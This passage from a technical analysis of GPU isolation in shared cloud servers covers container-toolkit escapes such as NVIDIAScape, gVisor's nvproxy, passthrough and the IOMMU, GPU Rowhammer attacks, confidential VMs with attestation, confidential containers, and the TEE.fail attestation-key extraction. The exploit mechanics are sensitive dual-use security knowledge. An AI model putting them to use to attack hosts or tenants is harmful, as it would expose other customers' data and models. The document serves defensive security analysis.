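Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this type of hook inherits the container image's environment variables unless configured not to. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Most are harmless, such as a preferred language, but a few tell Linux which library code to load into the program. Whoever builds an image can set them freely because they are meant for that person's own program. Here they also reached NVIDIA's privileged process, so a customer could use them to make that process run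 the customer's code as root on the host.

The fault was in the trust boundary, because the host's side read settings written on the customer's side as if the operator had chosen them. None of the container's restrictions failed. The capabilities, seccomp filter and namespaces apply to the customer's program, and the hook ran outside them. The attack needed no memory corruption and, unlike Copy Fail, no kernel bug. The toolkit is written largely in Go, as gVisor is, but a memory-safe language doesn't stop a privileged program from loading the wrong code. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a three-line image definition.

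NVIDIA learned of the flaw on 17 May 2025 through the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and published its security bulletin on 15 July. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), rates the severity at 9.0 out of 10. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8. Before 1.17.5, it existed only in the toolkit's CDI mode, which uses a newer standard for describing devices to containers. The GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs on Kubernetes, also installs the toolkit. Wiz lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.1 as affected, but the official record lists them only up to 25.3.0, so anyone running 25.3.1 should check which toolkit version it installed. Users who could not upgrade could disable the hook.

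Wiz estimated that the flaw affected "thousands of organizations", reasoning that many managed GPU services at all the major cloud providers rely on the toolkit. It gives no count to support this, and it sells a product that finds vulnerable copies. Wiz makes a stronger case that the services most at risk were those that run customers' images on shared GPU servers. These services give an attacker everything the attack requires, and root on the host exposes the other customers' data and models. Wiz had already used similar container escapes to reach customer data at two such services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. The day after NVIDIA's record appeared, the US agency CISA noted no known exploitation, but this does not rule out later exploitation.

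To exploit NVIDIAScape, an attacker has to control the container image, or at least its settings. An attacker who gets in through a malicious model file or by hijacking an inference server arrives after the hook has finished, so they could not use the flaw unless they could also alter an image that the server would start later. Wiz considers it realistic for an attacker to get a malicious image started, either through an image repository they can already write to or by tricking a developer into running the image.

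### Flaws before and after NVIDIAScape

An earlier, similar flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, could let a crafted image access the host's files under the default configuration, according to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The flaw was a race between check and use, a type of error that gVisor's developers had objected to in older sandboxes. The first patch was incomplete, according to a February 2025 item in *容器逃逸*, a page of container-escape news from the Taiwanese site iThome, and NVIDIA worked with Wiz on a full fix. The remaining vulnerability was listed separately as CVE-2025-23359.

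Another race condition followed in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives a publication date of 1 July and a severity score of 8.5. The score is lower than NVIDIAScape's mainly because the attack is harder to carry out. A successful attacker could run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no practical workaround, so operators have to upgrade.

| Flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Error | Last affected version | Fixed version |
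|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between check and use | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Incomplete fix for the previous flaw | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | Hook accepted the image's settings | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race between check and use | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Four entries in under two years is a poor record for one component, and the cause seems structural. The toolkit has to work on a directory tree prepared by a stranger, using privileges the stranger must not get. Each fix has closed one way to exploit this arrangement without changing it. These flaws are at least easier to repair than a kernel bug, because the toolkit starts anew for each container and upgrading it normally doesn't require restarting the server.

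Wiz recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtualization. That is sound advice, but its effect on a GPU server depends on whether the driver and the toolkit run on the customer's side of that barrier or the host's.

### Containers and gVisor: a driver on the host

In an ordinary container, the customer's program sends its commands straight to the host's driver, and the toolkit's privileged step runs on the host. A flaw in either can expose every customer on the server.

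gVisor keeps the driver on the host and puts a component called nvproxy, part of the Sentry, in front of it. For a file read the Sentry composes its own call to the host, but GPU commands get different treatment. nvproxy copies the command's data out of the program's memory, translates any pointers and file descriptors in it, and makes the corresponding ioctl call to the host's driver. It does not imitate the driver's logic. Most of the values that the attacker chose therefore arrive at the host's driver unchanged.

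nvproxy lets only permitted commands through to the driver. gVisor's developers built the list of permitted commands by running many GPU programs and recording the commands they used. The Sentry's seccomp filter contains the same list, so an attacker who has taken over the Sentry still can't send the driver anything else. By default, a sandbox gets only the functions for computing and for managing the GPU. Graphics and video require an extra setting, which gVisor's developers advise using sparingly because it exposes more of the driver.

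Whether gVisor stops an exploit for the NVIDIA driver depends on which driver command contains the bug. gVisor's filter blocks commands that nobody needs for running models, but it passes along the ones CUDA uses all the time, including any attack that uses them. Blocking rare commands is worthwhile because few Linux kernel bugs have been found in heavily used code, though nobody has shown that the same is true of NVIDIA's driver. gVisor's developers call it "much less effective" against flaws in the GPU driver and say that users must keep the driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor.

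Keeping the NVIDIA driver up to date is a little harder under gVisor. runsc accepts only the driver versions on its supported list, which follows the versions Google offers on GKE. If NVIDIA releases an urgent fix, an operator may have to wait for gVisor to add that version, or override the check and lose support.

Whether the toolkit's step still runs on the host depends on the installation. Operators can configure NVIDIA's container runtime to hand over to runsc instead of runc, but NVIDIA's software still prepares the container on the host first. Wiz demonstrated NVIDIAScape with the ordinary runtime, so its test doesn't show whether the attack also worked with runsc. The Sentry could not have stopped it, though, because hooks run outside the sandbox. The flaw in containerd's handling of image labels got past gVisor for the same reason. GKE attaches GPUs with Google's own software, so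 its TCB includes that software instead of NVIDIA's toolkit.

gVisor's developers were open about these limits from the start. The original design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), lists as a non-goal any isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and the hardware provide.

### Passthrough: a driver in the guest

A virtual machine with GPU passthrough removes the GPU driver from the host. Linux gives the virtual machine the GPU through a feature called VFIO. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains that the GPU is attached to VFIO instead of the host's driver, and that software in the sandbox operates the hardware directly. Docker's version is experimental and requires a GPU that nothing else is using.

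Giving a customer control of a GPU is unsafe unless something checks which memory addresses the GPU accesses. GPUs copy data to and from the server's main memory without involving the processor, a process called direct memory access (DMA). A customer who controls the GPU can tell it to copy to or from any address. Without a check, the customer could read and overwrite the memory of the host and every other guest, and the processor's guest mode would not prevent it.

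The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) is hardware between devices and main memory that translates and restricts the addresses a device uses, as page tables do for a program. Before the guest starts, the host's kernel fills in the IOMMU's tables so that every address the GPU uses either maps to that guest's memory or is blocked. Even a faulty or hostile driver in the guest then can't use the GPU to reach the memory of the host or other guests.

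The IOMMU can't always tell devices apart, so Linux sorts them into groups, the smallest sets it can isolate from one another. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* gives an example of two devices behind one bridge, a chip that connects them to the rest of the machine. To assign one of them, an administrator must also take the other away from the host's drivers. If a GPU shares a group with hardware the host needs, the operator has to move a card or choose another machine.

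With passthrough, a service can start the customer's container image inside the virtual machine, as Kata Containers does, so the toolkit's privileged step runs in the guest. A flaw like NVIDIAScape would then give the customer root only in a machine that the host already treats as untrusted. The host's safety now depends on the VMM, VFIO, the IOMMU and the code that programs the IOMMU. It also depends on the GPU's firmware, because the host has to reset the GPU and clear its memory before the next customer uses it. Passthrough does not affect flaws elsewhere on the host, such as PwnEscape in its networking code.

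GPU passthrough protects customers from one another only if each has a separate virtual machine. A small GPU cloud may rent large virtual machines with passthrough GPUs from a bigger provider and run several customers' containers inside each. The passthrough protects the bigger provider, but the small cloud's customers in each virtual machine share a guest kernel, driver and toolkit, so one could have used NVIDIAScape to attack the others.

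### Firecracker and GPUs

Not every VMM supports GPU passthrough. QEMU does, Kata's documentation explains how to use it with NVIDIA GPUs, and Cloud Hypervisor recently adopted Linux's newer interface for assigning devices. Firecracker's developers left passthrough out of the original design. The release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0 (June 2026) describe adding and removing virtual disks, memory and network cards while a microVM is running, but not physical GPUs. pkg.go.dev's *vfio* (2026), a device management package for several VMMs, returns an error when someone tries to attach a GPU to a Firecracker microVM. Contributors have proposed basic support.

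Firecracker doesn't support GPUs because doing so would conflict with its purpose of packing thousands of small functions onto a server. A GPU may write to a guest's memory at any moment, so the host has to keep that memory in place and can't reclaim the parts that the guest isn't using. The lack of GPU support matters less for agent sandboxes, since an agent's code seldom needs a GPU and the model that directs the agent runs on other machines.

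Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) reports on an experimental project by the company Nestri that gives KVM guests a virtual device for sharing a GPU without passthrough. Software on the host must then operate the GPU for all the guests. Such a design is closer to nvproxy than to passthrough, because guests can again reach an interface that has the host's driver behind it.

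| Level | Where the NVIDIA driver runs | Where the toolkit's privileged step runs | What the customer can reach on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host's kernel | Host | Every driver command |
| gVisor | Host's kernel | Host, or replaced by Google's software on GKE | Driver commands on nvproxy's list |
| Virtual machine with passthrough | Guest's kernel | Guest, if the customer uses containers there | VFIO and the VMM; the IOMMU limits the GPU |
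| Firecracker, version 1.16.0 | No GPU | Not needed | No GPU interface |

### Dividing one GPU between customers

In the cases described so far, each customer could have had a separate GPU. Providers often want to split one GPU among several customers, because a small model may leave most of an expensive chip idle.

With time slicing, the driver runs one customer's work on the GPU for a moment, then switches to another's, while the data of both may stay in GPU memory. The GPU's page tables confine each program's work to its own memory, as long as the driver has set them up properly and nobody can alter them. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends against time-sharing a GPU between gVisor sandboxes because the sandboxes are not fully isolated from each other on the GPU.

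Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a hardware partitioning feature on NVIDIA's larger data-centre GPUs, can split a chip into as many as seven instances. Each has its own processing cores, its own share of the cache and its own section of memory, reached by separate paths. A neighbour's work can't evict data from the cache or compete for the same memory channel, which removes many of the timing signals that time slicing leaves. But containers on separate instances still send their commands to the same driver in the host's kernel, so a bug there can affect both. gVisor can't easily be added to cover that gap, because nvproxy doesn't support the device files that MIG mainly relies on.

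NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines use one GPU at the same time. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* explains that vGPU relies on the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host, while passthrough bypasses the manager and lets only one guest's driver use the GPU. With vGPU, each customer keeps a separate guest driver, but the host again has to trust NVIDIA's code.

### Leftover data

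Two programs on one GPU can affect each other even without a mistake on the CPU side. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khan of Trail of Bits disclosed a clear example, LeftoverLocals, in January 2024. Some GPUs did not clear their small, fast on-chip memory between programs, so an attacker could run a simple GPU program to read whatever the previous one had left there. Sorensen and Khan used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user, even when the two users were in separate containers. It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not NVIDIA, and the manufacturers have since issued fixes.

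Neither gVisor nor a separate guest kernel would have helped, because they control system calls, main memory and devices, and the data had never left the GPU. The driver and the kernel could not have refused anything the attacker's program did, since every GPU program may read its own working memory.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks corrupt data instead of reading leftover data. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows, and reading one row very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. An attacker can thus change memory that the page tables bar them from accessing. In 2025, a University of Toronto team demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, flipping one bit in an image-recognition model's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

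Two attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, flip bits in the GPU's page tables rather than in model weights. This lets the attacker's program reach other users' memory, first on the GPU and then in the server's main memory. Andrew Kwong, who worked on GDDRHammer, called the result "complete compromise of the machine" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting according to Schneier's post. When it is on, the altered page tables can still point to addresses in main memory, but the IOMMU blocks access to memory the GPU isn't allowed to use.

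GPUBreach, a third attack, works even with the IOMMU on. When the driver runs on the host, the IOMMU has to let the GPU access some host memory, including buffers that the driver uses to communicate with the GPU. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026), the attack corrupts those buffers, which triggers memory errors in NVIDIA's kernel driver and leads to a root shell. The driver trusted data in its own memory, much as the toolkit's hook had trusted its own settings. The attack also extracted secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptography library. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* nonetheless describes the IOMMU as effective against most direct memory attacks.

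gVisor would probably not block GPUBreach. The hammering is ordinary GPU work that never passes through nvproxy as a command, the corrupted data arrives through DMA, and gVisor does not check DMA buffers. Passthrough changes who gets hurt. The buffers and the faulty driver then belong to the attacker's own guest, and the IOMMU has no reason to let the GPU reach anything on the host. The attacker would gain root in the guest, which a paying customer usually has already. The researchers' demonstrations did not cover this case, but it follows from where the driver's memory is.

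Researchers have shown these attacks on only some types of GPU memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the researchers found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs they tested vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. The large GPUs on which companies train and serve the biggest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory, and the GPUHammer team produced no bit flips on the one such card it tested, an A100. That is reassuring for now, but attacks on ordinary computer memory also began with a few chip types and spread as researchers learned more. GDDR6 cards are common at cheaper GPU clouds, where sharing is also most attractive.

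NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit. ECC uses some of the memory, slows the GPU somewhat, and isn't available on every model. MIG should also limit hammering, because it keeps different customers' data out of adjacent memory rows. A GPU assigned whole to one customer holds no other customer's data to flip. Time slicing leaves customers most exposed, because different customers' data can lie in adjacent rows of the same chip, even when each customer has a separate virtual machine.

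## Confidential VMs: an encrypted virtual machine with an encrypted GPU

GPU passthrough moves the NVIDIA driver into the customer's virtual machine, but the host can still read that machine's memory. A company that loads secret weights on a rented server must therefore trust the provider's staff, and trust that no other tenant will take over the host. A confidential VM removes most of the need for that trust.

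Intel supports confidential VMs through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD through Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. The GPU mode works only with TDX or SEV-SNP. Suppose a company wants to run its inference server on such a machine. It has encrypted the model file and keeps the decryption key on its own server.

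### Memory that the host cannot read

The host still creates the virtual machine and loads its first software. The processor computes a hash of that software, a short number that changes if the software does, and keeps it for later. The processor also gives the machine its own memory key. A circuit in the memory controller uses the key to encrypt data written to the machine's private memory and decrypt data read from it, so the guest's programs run unchanged. The host never holds the key, so it can copy only unreadable ciphertext from that memory.

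Encryption alone would not stop the host from tampering. The host's kernel maintains the tables that map guest addresses to physical memory, so it could try to swap two encrypted pages or restore an old copy of one. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) explain in *C8s*, a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, that the hardware detects such changes, so the guest always sees the data it last wrote. AMD calls this protection SNP, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, recommend it over AMD's older encryption for that reason. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), Intel combines its usual virtualization hardware and memory encryption with the TDX Module, Intel software that runs on the processor out of the host's reach.

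The guest also has to exchange data with devices, so it marks some memory pages as shared, and devices can access only those. The guest encrypts its disk data and network traffic before putting them there. That is enough for devices that only store or carry data, but a GPU has to compute on unencrypted weights and text, so it needs its own protection.

### Starting the GPU

NVIDIA publishes few details of its confidential mode. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed how it works. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls made by the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine had AMD processors and passed one H100 through to a confidential VM.

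An H100 contains several small control processors besides the cores that do the arithmetic. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, starts first, and the hardware checks its firmware. The driver in the guest then supplies firmware for another, the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The driver has to leave this firmware in shared memory, where the host could alter it. The security processor copies the first piece and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting it run, and that piece does the same for the rest, so altered firmware doesn't start.

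The driver and the GPU System Processor now agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a public value, then calculates the secret from the value it receives and a private value of its own. A host that records the messages can't calculate the secret. The driver and the processor use it to derive separate keys for different engines, transfer directions and privilege levels, with 44 keys in total on an H100.

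Normally the host can also read the GPU's control registers and memory through a range of addresses on the PCIe connection, which links the GPU to the processor. Confidential mode restricts this access with a firewall. Gu's team tested the firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the control range, four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. The share of reads that returned data fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what those positions contain, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay accessible.

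The firewall also blocks access to the part of GPU memory that holds the weights. The memory itself appears to be unencrypted, although Asad and colleagues write that confidential mode encrypts it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the protection as access control without encryption, which fits its finding that calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. Somebody who tapped the memory would therefore get readable weights. On an H100 the memory sits inside the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues expect that an attempt to open the package would probably destroy the chip. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has separate memory chips on its circuit board, so its weights would be more exposed to tapping if its memory is also unencrypted.

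### Moving data between the chips

The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so software in the guest encrypts each block of the weights with one of the agreed keys and puts it in a shared page called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the block, checks it and decrypts it into protected memory. Answers return the same way.

AES-GCM encryption adds a tag calculated from the data and the key. The receiver checks this tag, so it can detect a block that the host has altered. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host records a valid message and sends it again, the check fails because the receiver's counter has moved on.

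Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU System Processor but leaves their headers readable. A hostile host can find the command queue by searching memory for a page whose first entry is its own address. It can then see when commands are sent, and it could change the queue's pointers so that the GPU repeats, skips or reorders some of them. They also timed 4,394 transfers and found that 4,096-byte transfers took visibly longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so timing reveals something about a transfer's size.

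None of this exposed weights or users' text. But the researchers could not fully check the path that carries the weights, because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA. They saw this code fetching encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts the data, though they rated the path's protection as unknown. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

A newer method would let an approved GPU reach the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without bounce buffers. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system. Linux gained the first parts of this support in February 2026, but NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers then.

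Large models are spread over several GPUs, which exchange data through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. On Hopper servers, the host assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential VM, and the NVLink traffic is unencrypted. No other tenant shares the connection, but anyone who tapped it could read the data. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, so a provider can divide a server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different tenants. Yin and Wang ran two tenants at the same time with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own GPUs.

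The Fabric Manager, a program on the host, still sets the routes between the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can check its GPUs but not this program or the routes it has set. Encryption should keep a misdirected transfer unreadable. A tenant with only one GPU does not depend on those routes.

### Attestation before the key

So far the company has no evidence that any of this has happened. The operator could have started an ordinary virtual machine and claimed it was confidential. Attestation is meant to let the company check this before it sends its key.

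At the guest's request, the TDX Module on an Intel machine produces a report that includes the hash from start-up. The guest passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program on the host, which signs it with an Intel-certified key. Whoever checks the signed report, called a quote, verifies the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the hash with the one the company expects. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for confidential AI services, describes these steps and the separate check of the GPU.

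To verify the GPU, software in the guest sends it a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The GPU returns a report containing this number and 64 records, which hold hashes of components such as its firmware and settings. It signs the report with a key derived from its firmware and a secret fused into the chip during manufacture. The checker follows a chain of certificates from that key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct values and compares the records with it.

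The company's key server sends the model's key only after both checks succeed. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA's attestation service can verify the evidence from both chips together. The key server must also confirm that it is connected to the machine that produced the evidence. For encrypted connections, the C8s design does this by including in the report a public key that the guest generated, so another machine cannot present the report as its own. Once the guest has the key, it decrypts the weights in its private memory and passes them to the GPU.

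Some of this depends on the guest's own software. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can use the GPU only after its attestation succeeds, while Gu and colleagues describe the final switch to a ready state as the user's choice. A guest with badly written start-up software might skip the GPU check. The company can rule that out only because the processor's report identifies the guest's software, so the processor check has to come first.

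A matching hash shows that the expected software started on a genuine chip, but it does not show that the software is free of bugs or cover everything that happens later. Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose study of confidential containers appears below, note that the hardware's evidence covers only the initial operating system, which makes the application harder to verify. Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* lists attestation among the hardest parts to implement correctly in production. A company that accepts any valid signature without comparing the hash has confirmed only that some software started on a genuine Intel chip.

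When the machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys and the GPU clears its protected memory before another customer can use it.

### What leaves the trusted computing base, and what enters

The table compares the TCB for the secrecy and integrity of the company's data on a virtual machine with GPU passthrough.

| Component | In the TCB of an ordinary VM | In the TCB of a confidential VM |
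|---|---|---|
| Host's operating system, VMM and administrators | Yes | No |
| Processor and its firmware | Yes | Yes |
| GPU and its firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation keys of Intel or AMD, and of NVIDIA | No | Yes |
| Attestation verifier, its list of correct values, and the key server | No | Yes |
| Guest's firmware, kernel, drivers and privileged services | Yes | Yes |

The host leaves the TCB only for secrecy and integrity, since it can still deny service.

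Anyone who obtained one of the vendors' attestation keys could sign a false report, and the company would send its model key to an unprotected machine. A mistake in the verifier's list of correct values has the same effect.

The guest remains the largest part of what users must trust. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts TDX with SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program and needs only a minimal operating system library. TDX users must trust the whole guest operating system and its services, but they can run ordinary Linux software, including large AI frameworks, with little adaptation.

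Firmware also becomes a more important target. Cyberus Technology reports 58 published flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP up to mid-2024, of which 81% let the host attack the guest and 53% were in firmware. An ordinary host can read a guest without exploiting any flaw, so the count isn't evidence that confidential VMs are worse than ordinary ones. But the flaws do make customers depend on firmware updates, which the host's operator normally installs. Attestation helps because a customer can refuse to send its key to a server whose report shows outdated firmware.

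Threat models differ most over physical access. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can listen to the PCIe connection, replace the GPU's firmware or move the GPU to another machine, but they exclude sophisticated attacks such as opening a chip's package. Schambach and colleagues assume that the attacker may probe memory. Asad and colleagues are more cautious about how much protection they claim. They trust whoever runs the building not to probe the memory connections or replace memory modules, though that is often the same company whose administrators they distrust. Their caution seems right, because physical attacks such as TEE.fail have broken current designs.

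### A hostile program inside the encrypted machine

Memory encryption does not stop a malicious model file, because the file's code runs inside the guest. Attestation doesn't help either, because it covers the software the guest started with, and the guest downloads the file later.

A confidential VM protects the host no better than an ordinary VM does. A tenant who rents one on an unpatched host could still attempt an exploit like PwnEscape, because the host's kernel has to process the guest's network packets even when the guest's private memory is encrypted.

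The host may be less protected from the customer than it is with Firecracker. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the first general release of a reference design for GPU work in confidential containers. The design uses QEMU, a much larger VMM than Firecracker, and the operator has to trust it to contain the customer. The operator also can't examine the guest's private memory for signs of an attack in progress.

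### When a neighbour captures the host

If a rival tenant on the same server exploits a flaw like PwnEscape and becomes root on the host, the rival can read every ordinary virtual machine there. The company's confidential VM is much better protected because it is designed on the assumption that the host is hostile.

If the rival copies the company's memory, it gets only ciphertext. The rival can detach the company's GPU and assign it to another machine, but the GPU first deletes its keys and clears its protected memory. If the rival starts an altered copy of the company's virtual machine, the hash no longer matches and the key server does not send the model's key. An unaltered copy might get the key, but the rival would have no more access to its memory than to the original's.

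The rival can still shut the machine down or delay it, and can watch the timing and size of its transfers. The most serious remaining route of attack is the data the host supplies to the guest. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Linux network driver in the guest did not check a length received from the virtual network card. A hostile host could use such a fault to corrupt the guest kernel's memory, so the company has to keep that kernel patched.

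Confidential VMs work particularly well against this attacker. A rival who broke in through software has no access to the hardware, so it doesn't matter to the company that the threat model excludes physical attacks. Software attacks on the confidential VM itself, such as Fabricked and TDXRay, remain a threat. The protection also covers only customers who chose it and checked the attestation, so the attacker can still steal data from ordinary virtual machines on the same server.

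### Confidential containers

Most companies manage their services through Kubernetes rather than one virtual machine at a time. The open-source Confidential Containers project adapts Kata Containers for these companies by starting each Kubernetes pod in a confidential VM. NVIDIA's reference design applies the same approach to GPUs.

The project inherits its design from Kata, which has a different trust boundary. In Kata, a host program called the shim sends requests to the agent inside the guest, such as starting a container, attaching storage or running a command. Ordinary Kata protects the host from the guest, so the agent can safely obey the host. In a confidential VM the host is the suspected attacker, and it can use the same requests to reach the guest's data without breaking the memory encryption.

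Confidential Containers filters that channel. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*, a policy running inside the guest can block malicious requests from the host. The protection depends on what the policy allows.

Schambach and colleagues warned in 2026 that a Kubernetes administrator can enter a confidential VM with the command "kubectl exec", in effect as root. The agent inside the guest runs the command on the decrypted data, so the administrator does not need to break any encryption. An outsider who steals the administrator's password gets the same access. The hardware would report nothing unusual, since the VM started with the correct software.

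The warning is accurate for a permissive policy but too broad for confidential containers in general. In *How to debug confidential containers securely*, Esposito and Banerjee (2025) explain that the project's standard threat model does not trust the cluster administrator, and so does not trust attempts to enter a pod or read its logs. A strict policy can refuse these attempts, but a Red Hat development ticket described the default policy as "allow-all". It proposed a restrictive default because users could unknowingly deploy a service with such commands enabled. The attestation must also cover the policy, or a hostile host could supply a permissive one.

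ENCLAVEX attests the application as well as the virtual machine. A module in the guest's kernel measures the running AI program, and a key service sends the decryption key only to that program. The designers also disable memory dumps in the guest's kernel, so that an administrator who gets in can't copy the key out of the program's memory. This helps, but root has many powers on Linux, and the kernel would also have to block every other route to that memory. Refusing the command outright is simpler where the company can do without it. Some of the designers work for Scontain, whose software the system uses.

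Liu and colleagues had tested this boundary more widely. Their tool, TBouncer, has one part inside the container and one on the host. It sends unexpected data in both directions and compares the results. They ran it on Confidential Containers, with both AMD and Intel processors, and on three systems that use SGX, and found twelve new bugs across the four systems.

In Confidential Containers, the guest did not verify storage that the host attached. A malicious host could load an encrypted container image, attach it to the guest and wait for the guest to decrypt it. The host could then read the contents and change the container's files. The researchers also confirmed that the host could run commands in the containers and read their logs. They recommend that the agent verify attached storage and include it in the attestation evidence.

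Kubernetes can also cause harm without reading any data. Liu and colleagues describe a MySQL database spread over several pods, in which each pod's number determines whether it acts as the leader. An attacker who controls the software that creates the pods can give two of them the number zero, and both then act as leader and write conflicting data. Each pod would pass attestation on its own. In their Kubernetes tests, the researchers found that the hardware's isolation held and that the weaknesses were in the layers above it.

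C8s addresses part of this problem by trusting Kubernetes less. Kubernetes can request any workload, but software inside the protected machine starts only container images on a signed list. C8s can use one confidential VM per pod or one for a whole Kubernetes server. The second option is easier to adopt, but all the containers on that server then share a guest kernel, so a hostile container needs only one flaw like Copy Fail to reach the others. Approving an image also doesn't stop an administrator from opening a shell in the running container, so a service needs a separate rule for that.

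CNCF's *Automating confidential containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) recommends Kyverno, a tool that fills in Kubernetes settings automatically, but Kyverno runs in the part of the cluster that Confidential Containers does not trust. The application's owner still has to verify the container images and the pod's settings through attestation and the agent's policy. A company that leaves those checks to its provider's administrators puts those administrators back into the trusted computing base (TCB).

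## Three attacks on confidential VMs: TEE.fail, Fabricked and TDXRay

A company can check every attestation itself and refuse its provider's administrators a shell, and still lose its data if the hardware's protection fails. That protection assumes that the ciphertext in memory reveals nothing, that the processor has set up its defences correctly, and that nobody can work out the guest's data by watching what it does. TEE.fail, Fabricked and TDXRay each broke one of these assumptions. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", the general term for hardware-protected environments such as confidential VMs.)

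### TEE.fail: tapping the memory modules

Intel's processors try to hide even the ciphertext from the host's software. According to Intel (2026), a host that reads a guest's private memory gets a fixed pattern instead. AMD's Zen 5 server processors can also hide ciphertext from the host. But the ciphertext still travels over the wires between the processor and the memory modules. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped those wires on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory.

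The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals to a recording instrument. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The recordings are useful because the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so an observer can tell when the same value is written to the same address again. If the value must be one of a few possibilities, and the observer has seen the ciphertext for each at that address, they can identify the value without breaking the cipher.

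SGX on consumer processors changed the encryption at every write, which prevented this. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker scheme to the move from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel discontinued the consumer version partly for performance reasons.

The attacker needs control of the host's kernel as well as physical access to attach an interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable TDX, and the researchers' equipment could observe only one channel. They therefore changed the kernel to place the data they wanted on the tapped module, and flushed the processor's caches to force the data across the wires. They also paused the protected program at chosen moments to keep it in step with the recording. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a three-minute attack.

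### From a signature to a forged machine

The main target was the key behind Intel's attestation. This key is specific to each processor and carries an Intel certificate. A second protected Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, uses it to certify the key that the Quoting Enclave uses to sign reports.

Each signature uses a fresh secret number, k. To calculate with k, the program first fills a table with precomputed values, then takes a few bits of k at a time and fetches the matching table entry. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's entries in encrypted form. When the program fetched an entry, they looked up its ciphertext and learned those bits of k. With all of k, the private key d follows from the ordinary signature equation:

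d = (s·k − h) / r, modulo n

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. The attack needed only one signing operation.

Programmers usually protect such code by making it constant-time, so that neither its running time nor the addresses it reads depend on the secret. This didn't stop the attack, because the interposer exposes the values themselves. On an AMD Zen 5 machine, the same approach extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a confidential VM.

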